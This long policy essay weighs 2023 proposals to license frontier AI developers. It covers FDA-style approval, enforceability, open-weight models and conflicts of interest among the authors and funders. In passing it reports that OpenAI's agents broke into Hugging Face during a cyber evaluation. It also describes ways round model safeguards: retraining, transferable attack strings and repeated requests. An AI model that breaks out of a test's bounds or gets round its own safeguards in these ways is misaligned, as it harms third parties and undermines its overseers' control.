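Daniel Carpenter wrote a history of the FDA and edited the book on capture with Moss. He and Carson Ezell, who also worked on the interview study with Wei, asked what conditions the FDA's way of regulating drugs needs to work at all, and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI. They did not judge whether the FDA's approach is efficient.

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product before going further, and uses the results to decide whether it may. Many rules require tests without giving anyone the power to refuse, as Biden's executive order did, while others restrict entry without requiring experiments. In approval regulation the two parts strengthen each other, because the company needs good test results to win approval, which lets the regulator insist on how the company runs the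 tests. Carpenter and Ezell add that the experiments are the main expense. Processing applications quickly and without a fee would therefore leave most of the burden in place.

The method has worked for drugs under conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule or device that stays the same | Developers and users keep modifying models |
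| Known companies | Patents and applications reveal who they are | The main developers are known, but many others build on their models |
| Measurable risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Developers register trials, and outside specialists take part | Records are incomplete and inconsistent |
| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely | Large training runs need data centres, but smaller or foreign ones are harder to see |
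| A manageable number of companies | Few compete to treat any one disease | Few at present, though costs may fall |

The first condition causes problems when a developer updates a model. Guha and colleagues ask how large a change must be before the developer has to apply again. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has already faced this problem. It has begun to let makers agree certain future updates in advance, but not changes that would take the device to a new setting or group of patients. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting. If every important update needed its own approval, developers would have to pay the $20 million in the example repeatedly, which would burden small companies most.

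Carpenter and Ezell think the third condition matters most. A drug trial can reveal how often a known injury occurs, because thousands of patients take the same drug, but tests on AI models mostly look for dangers that the testers have already imagined. They compare these tests to the stress tests that bank supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An unsuccessful drug also generally sits on a shelf and harms nobody, whereas thieves could copy and use an unreleased model. For this reason, the white paper had suggested licensing development as well, which would involve the regulator earlier and make the process longer.

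Even the FDA struggles to enforce the conditions it sets. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less supervision than banks do.

The last condition bears most directly on competition. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because the industry is an oligopoly, dominated by a few large companies, though they stress that nobody has proved this. A regulator can keep watch on a few companies, and large companies can afford to report to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already created posts or teams to document their work on catastrophic risk, while smaller organisations would be less able to comply. Critics of licensing usually treat concentration as one of its effects, but if Carpenter and Ezell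 are right, concentration also helps make licensing possible. Even without lobbying from the large companies, an agency that wanted its licences to work would then have reason to prefer an industry of five companies to one of fifty.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for an effective regime may not yet exist, but could develop. The FDA took decades to acquire its powers. A law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Reporting duties and better tests might similarly create the conditions for AI licences. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that a gradual approach assumes the early mistakes will be survivable.

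### Could a licence be both unenforceable and stifling?

In their June 2023 essay, published a few weeks after Altman's testimony, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement. Governments would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive and more international as training became cheaper. They also argued that licensing would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. A security flaw in one model could then affect thousands of applications, and a job applicant might be turned down everywhere because every employer used the same screening tool.

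Their main evidence on cost was Falcon, then one of the most capable openly available language models. Its developer used 384 chips for 60 days, and they estimated that such a model could cost less than $1 million. The rental prices they quote give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only near the low end, although they note that bulk buyers usually pay less. More importantly, Falcon was far below the threshold under discussion, 10^26 operations. Even with every chip at full speed, its training run would have taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Falcon shows that many organisations could build a useful language model in 2023, which is a good argument against licensing all of them, but it doesn't show that they could build a frontier model.

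Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a licence with a compute threshold was "perhaps" more feasible. They thought it would delay the spread of any given level of capability by a few years at most, until too many people could afford to reach it. The delay might be very valuable if laboratories used it to screen orders for dangerous DNA, or if researchers found ways to make models safer. If everyone merely waited, it would mostly benefit the companies with licences.

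The essay's two complaints can both be true because they concern different people. An early reply was that they can hardly be compatible, since a licence either holds back competitors or doesn't. But law-abiding companies obey a licence requirement even when the government can't catch those who break it. Radio licences kept honest competitors off the air, yet Wheeler's commission still had to hunt for pirates, one of whom was broadcasting from an attic in Brooklyn with an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. An AI licence could similarly deter a start-up with investors and a legal department while a criminal group, or a laboratory in a country with no such rule, carried on.

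The reply is stronger for the threshold the white paper had in mind. In 2023 a secret training run of 10^26 operations would have needed something like 10,000 chips for more than nine months. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies supplying the computing power could notice a run of that size. Very few developers could have evaded the rule, and very few small ones would have had to obey it, so both complaints would have been weak. They become more serious as computing gets cheaper, because the number of honest companies that need a licence grows, and so does the number of dishonest ones that can evade the rule. A fixed threshold could therefore be enforceable and fairly harmless at first, but eventually become unenforceable and harmful.

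### Subsidies, lighter rules and moving thresholds

The subsidies that the white paper suggested for smaller organisations would help with the cost. In the example, a developer whose training run cost $35 million would need about $15 million to bring its compliance burden back down from 58 to 14 per cent. A government could afford that for a few companies. But the money would not shorten the review or give a newcomer the reputation that established companies had built with the regulator.

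Regulators could also choose a lighter rule. Gans wanted cheaper licences and safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties as long as it meets certain conditions. Ideally, he wrote, developers would only register their models and then pay for any harm they caused. That would let start-ups reach customers sooner, and it seems reasonable for ordinary harms. It works badly for the disasters the white paper was concerned with, because a small company could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit beyond its means would give it little extra reason to be careful.

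Lighter rules also have fixed costs. Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing, and found feasibility problems with all four. Strict registration rules could concentrate development in large organisations, much as licences could, and might slow the outside researchers who produce much of what the public knows about these models. Audits need agreed standards, but New York City required bias audits of AI hiring tools before it had decided what an audit should measure, and had to postpone enforcement twice.

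Guha and colleagues also doubt that models are always the right thing to regulate. They examined the help a chatbot had given students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in planning a pandemic, and found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the danger lies in access to laboratories and materials, regulators could control those directly without licensing AI companies. That was a fair criticism of the evidence available in 2023, but a test of that year's chatbots can't show how much help later models would give. It also leaves out dangers that need no laboratory, such as attacks on computer systems.

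Regulators could instead keep the licence but apply it only to models trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run to date. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, developers would release 11 notable models of that size in 2030, and in its cautious scenario only three. The burden would stay on the leading companies, as Altman said he wanted. But if a model trained with 10^26 operations could help make a biological weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2030, when the rule might no longer cover new models of that size.

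The falling threshold considered in the white paper would be better for safety but worse for competition. If the threshold dropped to 10^25 while the price of a chip-hour fell to 50 cents, the cheapest model covered by the rule would cost about $3.5 million to train. The $20 million compliance programme would cost nearly six times as much as that training run, and the $5 million project that the original threshold was meant to exempt would need a licence.

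## Would the rules have shut out openly released models?

The 2023 proposals did not call for a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But several of the white paper's safety duties assume that a developer still controls its model after release, which is no longer true once the weights are published. If those duties had become law, a company might have had to keep a frontier model on its own servers. The number of open-weight models affected would have depended on the computing threshold, because some of the best have needed surprisingly little computing.

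### Duties that continue after release

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep assessing a model after release, for instance every three months, and to tighten its safeguards if it proved more dangerous than expected. Developers would also need to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, and the paper suggested that they could keep this ability by not open-sourcing a model until doing so looked safe enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a customer, change a filter or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can only offer a new version, which people may not use. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, later raised the same problem.

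The white paper also sketched four levels of risk, with different terms of release for each.

| Result of the risk assessment | Suggested terms of release | Could the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm very unlikely, even if others improve the model | No extra restrictions | Yes |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model, perhaps for 12 months | Not at first |
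| Some uses severely dangerous, others safe | Check customers' identities, limit retraining, forbid some uses | No |
| Severe risk that the developer cannot confidently reduce | No release | No |

The second level would probably have caused the most argument, because a developer would have had to withhold the weights even though its testers had found nothing seriously wrong. The example for this level was an assistant that can read and synthesise scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights. That arguably describes many open-weight models of 2026.

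Anderljung and colleagues took this drawback seriously, calling open-sourcing an important public good. They compared the delay to how security researchers keep a flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to fix it. But that secrecy usually ends when the fix is ready, and they set no date for publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Open weights matter to competition because they let a company build on a capable model without training one or depending on the firm that did. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, so the hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of computing. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models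 on Cyber?* reports that a long run at advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that got about as far in the attacks.

Subsidies for compliance costs would not have solved this problem. If a licence forbids publishing a model's weights, it doesn't help a developer who plans to publish them, even if it is free and granted instantly.

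### Howard's argument

Four days after the white paper came out, Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that rules of this kind could be far more dangerous than the models. Jeremy Howard is a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. He had begun the essay as a review of a draft that Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung gave him, and the white paper acknowledges his feedback. He in turn thanks Yonadav Shavit, another of its authors, for helping to strengthen the essay. Anderljung and Leung had clearly sought out a hostile reader, though the acknowledgement did not mean that he agreed with them.

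Howard reasons that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people won't do harm with it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee cannot let the public have the model itself. The public gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its workings and use it to build its successor, so if AI keeps improving, their advantage grows with each generation.

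Everyone who cares about power would then want full access. Large companies and governments could pay the roughly $100 million that Howard thought a frontier model cost. Criminals could steal a copy, since the weights are only numbers in a file. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the AI companies or the licensing agency. Most law-abiding people would still have only the restricted service, and Howard thought such a large difference in power would end in subjugation or violence. He argued that closing the gaps in enforcement would make things worse, because people can pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, so the state would have to watch everybody's machines.

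His argument was about a future in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If progress stops short of that, he wrote, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which would be "a shame, but we can live with it". The white paper was concerned with the same future, so pointing out how dangerous AI might become isn't enough to answer him.

The first step in Howard's argument is the weakest. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm above what people could do without it. They did not ask for a guarantee that nobody could misuse a model. By their test a pen is not dangerous, and in their view neither were the models of 2023. Howard's conclusion follows only for models that are dangerous by that test. Their white paper would give the public only restricted access to those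 models, and they concede that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. As remedies, they propose government support for wide access to low-risk systems and powers to stop abuses of market dominance, but neither would give outsiders full use of the most capable models.

Howard proposed regulating the use of AI instead of its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable, but its maker generally would not be unless it had been negligent. Risky uses such as medicine would have their own rules. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need an audit first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment directly. Howard admitted that securing every benchtop DNA printer that could make a pathogen would be a big job, but said it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the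 world's computers.

Like the similar idea from Guha and colleagues, this works less well for cyberattacks, where the equipment to secure includes every computer without the latest update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

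Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Howard could reply that running agents is a use, but this use took place during the developer's own testing, and a rule covering it would closely resemble a rule on development.

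### The case for openness in autumn 2023

At the end of October, just before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Around the same time, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models.

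Both men signed a joint statement on openness that Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, published on 31 October. The statement acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society naive or even dangerous.

Many of these people had money at stake. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 in July. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) points out that a company that does this can bring outsiders' improvements back into its own products. Meta's licence also limited the model's openness by excluding commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbidding anyone to train other language models on Llama 2's output. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies,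 which could save money by building on free models. Mozilla had put $30 million into its own open-source AI venture, and another signatory, Julien Chaumond, had co-founded Hugging Face. But academics with no such product signed too, and the companies that LeCun accused stood to gain from the opposite policy because they sold access to closed models.

Some companies have interests on both sides. Microsoft, which called for licensing in 2023, now hosts a July 2026 industry letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed it by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Microsoft's cloud business can sell access to these models no matter who trained them.

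### Once the weights are public

Seger and colleagues gave the fullest reply to the advocates of openness. Three of them, including Anderljung, had also worked on the July white paper, so the reply largely restates the same position. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably could not yet cause the most extreme harms. But they claimed that some models in the near future would be too risky to publish, at least initially.

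They gave several reasons why publication is different from selling access. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and people who want to exploit a flaw have no reason to install the corrected version. Anyone can also run the model without its filters. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant deleting a single line of code. Someone with the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning can retrain a model to restore abilities that its developer removed, though adding new dangerous abilities is harder because it takes suitable data and more computing power. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that overcame safeguards, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

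Later testing supports the point about safeguards. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Howard had compared open models to open-source software, where many people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues doubted that the comparison holds, since flaws in a model take longer to study, often have no straightforward fix, and persist in products that other companies have built on it. Both sides can find support in the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which is what Howard hoped open models would make possible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic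 quoted in the same article, finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

As alternatives to publication, Seger and colleagues suggested releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and putting important decisions under democratic oversight. These measures could provide much of the outside scrutiny that Mozilla's signatories wanted. They would do much less for competition, because a start-up cannot use an auditor's access to build a product or to host the model at a lower price.

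### Did open models disappear?

Howard warned in 2023 that the European Union's AI Act might in effect ban open-source foundation models. The final act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts their developers from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model under a free and open licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it excludes users above a certain size, as Llama 2's did.

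The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of the largest models therefore still face the difficulty of controlling a model once it is published, but the act does not forbid them to publish.

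The American government also held off on restricting open models. Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration to study open weights. In its July 2024 report, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it recommended monitoring the risks. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The framework reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

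Open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI combined the results of many tests into a single score and measured how many months the best open model was behind the best available model on each day from January to late May 2026. The lag averaged four months, allowing for statistical uncertainty. AISI compared the release dates of open and closed models that did about equally well on 70 short cyber tasks and in simulated attacks on computer networks.

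| Tests | Open models assessed | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Cyber, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Cyber, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The general gap grew slightly while AISI's cyber gap shrank, so there is no clear trend. Epoch AI's four-month gap would become six months if an open model had to beat the closed model's score. The true gap may also be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't release their best models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

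These figures show that open developers could keep up when no law required a licence, but not what a licence would have done. They count against the part of Howard's argument that doesn't depend on regulation, in which the holders of the best models use them to pull further ahead. A short gap means stronger competition, but it also leaves defenders only a few months before similar abilities are available without safeguards.

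Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimate, it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the white paper's 10^26. A blanket exemption below that threshold would have covered Kimi K2.5 and the leading open models of 2025 whose training computation Epoch AI has estimated. But Anderljung and colleagues also suggested minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. At two orders, 10^24, the requirements would have applied to Kimi K2.5, so the effect on open models would have depended heavily on that little-noticed suggestion.

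An American licence would have had limited power over Chinese developers, who now publish most of the leading open models. It could have stopped American companies from hosting those models, but it could not have stopped Chinese developers such as Moonshot from publishing them. Leading American companies have kept the weights of their best models private even though no law requires it. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to fear that rivals will train cheaper models to imitate theirs. Even Meta offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service.

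The Chinese government may now restrict openly released models, as critics feared Washington would. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that in October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI models that meet technical criteria such as 10^26 FLOP of training computation, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The leaderboard criterion could apply to an open model however little computation it had used. The ministry responsible calls the controls limited, and they would not cover ordinary online access to AI services. Public consultation on the draft runs until 15 November.

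## Did company co-authors and funders compromise the proposals' independence?

The July white paper had 24 authors, nine of whom had a tie to a company that develops AI. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage listed OpenAI on the title page, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho listed Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz listed Microsoft. The other three had looser ties. Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI after the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Yonadav Shavit, of Harvard, did his part of the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

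Who did the work matters more than how many co-authors came from companies. Barnhart, Leung and O'Keefe were among the six lead authors, and a note on the title page credits Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe most fully, for writing, research and setting the paper's direction. So two of the three people most responsible for the text worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency seven weeks earlier.

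The note adds that neither an author nor the author's organisation necessarily agrees with every claim, so OpenAI promised nothing by letting its staff take part. The note also counts giving feedback or attending a workshop on a draft as a contribution. Some of the nine authors with company ties may have done no more than that, but so may some of the 15 without, so having those 15 is less reassuring than it seems.

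### The money behind the research centre

Four authors, including Anderljung, listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as an affiliation. In an undated statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI says that it takes no donations from for-profit organisations. Most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GovAI asks staff with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the centre's related decisions, but this rule doesn't appear to restrict them from writing a paper with people from OpenAI.

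According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given the centre nearly $3 million by July 2022, compared with about $770,000 from two other funders combined. Another $3 million followed in May 2023, two months before the white paper came out, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023). This was general support for the centre, not funding specifically for the white paper.

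Open Philanthropy had its own links to AI developers, which Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described in October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Anderljung and colleagues thank Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for their feedback or input, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

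Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called the idea that money motivated the group or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, Anthropic's success won't make him richer but will give his philanthropy more to spend.

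Not everyone with these links supported licensing, the white paper's strictest option. Clark, a co-founder of the developer with the closest ties to GovAI's main funder, had tweeted in June that he opposed licensing regimes for AI because the idea "looks like picking winners".

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Anderljung and Tim Fist had posts, had also received Open Philanthropy grants. Nine of the 24 authors had company ties, and including everyone who listed GovAI or this think tank brings the total to 14. That total reflects how small the field was. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid the additional five to write the paper, and two of them, Anton Korinek and Robert Trager, also had university posts.

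### Fellows in Congress

Politico focused on a fellowship programme. Open Philanthropy had effectively created a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022, and through it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who had just published his licensing outline with Hawley, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

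Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because fellows might help write laws affecting companies their funder had ties to. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions. Showing that the fellow had influenced the plan would require a draft or an email. Blumenthal had little need for a fellow to suggest licensing, since Altman and Marcus had both recommended it at his hearing in May.

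Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the institute doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes, and that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. He had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Whether Horizon formally screens applicants may not matter much, because people who already worry about these risks are more likely to apply.

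Zwetsloot's best argument was that Congress has too few technical experts of its own to withstand corporate lobbying. If he is right, sending the fellows home would make senators more dependent on the companies. But this is a reason to have experts on staff, and Congress could pay for them itself, as Zwetsloot agreed it should.

The accusation became stronger as others repeated it. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Politico had found the fellows' placements, and the OpenAI background of Blumenthal's fellow, on Horizon's public website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the narrower complaint that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

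An email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND research institute, is better evidence of hidden influence. In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people at another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. The same month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risks. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished, and that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. Even if both statements are true, the staffers had a plan for licensing AI developers that the public could not read or criticise.

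### Were the authors biased?

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to favour one side, whether or not they act on it. One of the white paper's co-authors wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a post published the same day as the paper, that companies have relevant expertise but also "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms of regulation. The co-author was discussing industry's part in the whole debate and did not accuse the OpenAI and DeepMind staff who had worked on the paper, but the remark applies to them as well.

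The public case for bias has relied mostly on who employed and funded whom. Those ties are a good reason to read the paper suspiciously, but they don't establish what anybody did. Stronger evidence would be drafts in which company staff deleted a strict requirement, instructions from an employer, or authors whose views changed when they took the job.

One of Wei's interviewees said companies support people who already agree with them, and a philanthropic funder can do the same. One aim stated in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* is to identify and empower capable people who want advanced AI to bring lasting, broad benefit, and GovAI is one of the examples given. Such funding could produce a large, well-paid group of researchers who sincerely agree with one another, while people with other concerns struggle to find jobs.

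The idea of licensing could have arisen without the companies. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, in which 52 per cent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. In an April 2023 survey, support was 70 per cent. Marcus, who was not an ally of the companies, also asked for an approval process. This evidence makes it less necessary to explain what OpenAI's staff wrote by pointing to their employer, though it does not show that they were impartial.

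Disclosure is the other common defence, and for the white paper it is a fairly good one. The first page listed the authors' affiliations, including Shavit's contract, and the launch post described the authors as coming from academia, think tanks and industry. They therefore did not present the paper as independent of the companies. The funding was harder to see, because a title page shows where people work but not who funds those institutions. Disclosure also gives readers a reason to be careful without showing which parts of the paper need that care. The paper says that its authors disagreed about how to define frontier AI, for example, but not who took which side.

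Many of the accusers, including Andreessen and LeCun, had interests of their own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and one of the main critics in Politico's reporting, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so he had a rival agenda to defend, though not a financial one. Dismissing arguments because of such interests would rule out most people on both sides, so it is more useful to look at what the paper asked for.

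### Did the text favour the companies?

To show that the white paper's independence was compromised, a critic could look for places where it treats developers more gently than independent writers did at the time. A few weeks before the paper appeared, Marcus (2023) listed the minimum he wanted from governments in *Controlling AI*, which makes it a useful comparison. The launch post is also useful because it didn't need any company employee's agreement.

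| | White paper | Marcus | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Foundation models that could be severely dangerous | Any AI deployed at large scale | Frontier models |
| Approval | A licence, as the strictest of several options | Required, with proof that benefits outweigh risks | Some form of licence probably needed |
| Outside checks | Experts examine the model, particularly before release | Independent audits after release | Government can audit companies or appoint others to do it |
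| Liability for harm | Not among the options for compliance | Strong liability laws | For some harms, even if the company has met the licence's terms |
| Copyright and labelling | Not among the suggested standards | Opt-in for copyrighted work, labels on AI output | Not mentioned |

Liability is the critics' best example. The launch post proposed it in addition to licensing because a licence could otherwise become a "tick box" exercise, in which a company that has done the paperwork has nothing more to fear. Any developer would prefer a licence without liability, and the paper that company staff helped to write proposed that. The innocent explanation is incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models that could do such serious harm that remedies after the event would not be enough, which explains why they didn't rely on lawsuits but doesn't justify leaving them out.

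The paper's plan for writing safety standards also favors the leading companies. Developers would first try out safety practices in partnership with academics and civil society. Those practices could then become industry standards, and eventually national and international ones. Other people would have a say at each stage, but the companies would in effect write the first draft. Dickinson's warning about internal procedures that turn into "best practices" closely fits this plan.

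But other parts of the text would have cost the companies a lot, such as the power to bar an offender from the market. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted outside examiners to have enough access, time and money to do the work properly, and to publish their results or report them to a regulator. An author who cared only about OpenAI's profits is unlikely to have proposed these measures unless they expected none of them to become law.

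Independent writers also disagreed too much to serve as a single standard of comparison. Marcus was stricter than the white paper, while Howard, who had no part in writing it, would generally have spared developers from liability unless they were negligent. Kapoor and Narayanan opposed licensing altogether. That summer, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. This was milder than licensing, since the government would learn which models exist without gaining the power to refuse permission, but it overlapped with the white paper. Hadfield had co-written the white paper and listed OpenAI among her affiliations there, and the paper itself included registration among its building blocks. The overlap shows how hard it was in 2023 to find a proposal that nobody with a company tie had worked on.

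Anderljung and colleagues also warned about the outcomes that critics feared. They conceded that licensing could centralise power. They wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that governments should "actively" combat this effect. They saw an "ongoing risk" that rules based on private-sector expertise would favour industry at society's expense. They also worried that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to decide who builds advanced AI.

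To limit capture, they suggested that regulators should

- involve many different interest groups in making rules,
- rely on independent expertise and reassess the rules regularly,
- make former regulators wait before they work for a regulated company,
- rotate staff between roles.

They also wanted governments to hire experts and to consult academia and civil society before carrying out any of the proposals.

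Although these precautions are sensible, and most are standard advice, they miss some of what critics complained about. The waiting period applies to officials who leave for a company, but not to someone who leaves OpenAI to work for a senator the next month. Nothing on the list limits how much of a safety standard a developer's staff may write, or requires researchers to disclose who funds them.

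These passages deserve only limited credit, because a company loses nothing by warning about capture. The suggested powers to stop abuses of market dominance could have been expensive for Microsoft or Google, but they get a single sentence near the end of a long paper, with almost no detail. A legislator in a hurry could easily have adopted the licensing proposal and left out the precautions. The later lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on actual bills is better evidence of what they wanted.

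### Who was missing?

Marcus worried less about anyone's motives than about who helped write the rules. He had sat three feet from Altman throughout the hearing and thought him at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but he didn't think this mattered, because Microsoft could race ahead whatever Altman believed. He feared rules that "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". In May, Vice-President Kamala Harris had met technology executives about AI, and the announcement scarcely mentioned scientists. Marcus argued that if the big companies wrote the rules "without outside input", the rules would probably be wrong. He wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society to be involved. Marcus is a scientist, so he was partly asking for a role for people like himself, but this doesn't make the request unreasonable.

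The white paper was better than the Harris meeting by that standard. Academics from several universities co-wrote it, and the 34 people thanked for comments include Howard, who thought the whole approach dangerous. But no author listed an affiliation with a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. Anderljung and colleagues wanted consumer representatives to help write safety standards, yet none appears to have helped write the proposal. People who study biased hiring software, or are harmed by it, might have asked for something about liability or the models already in use.

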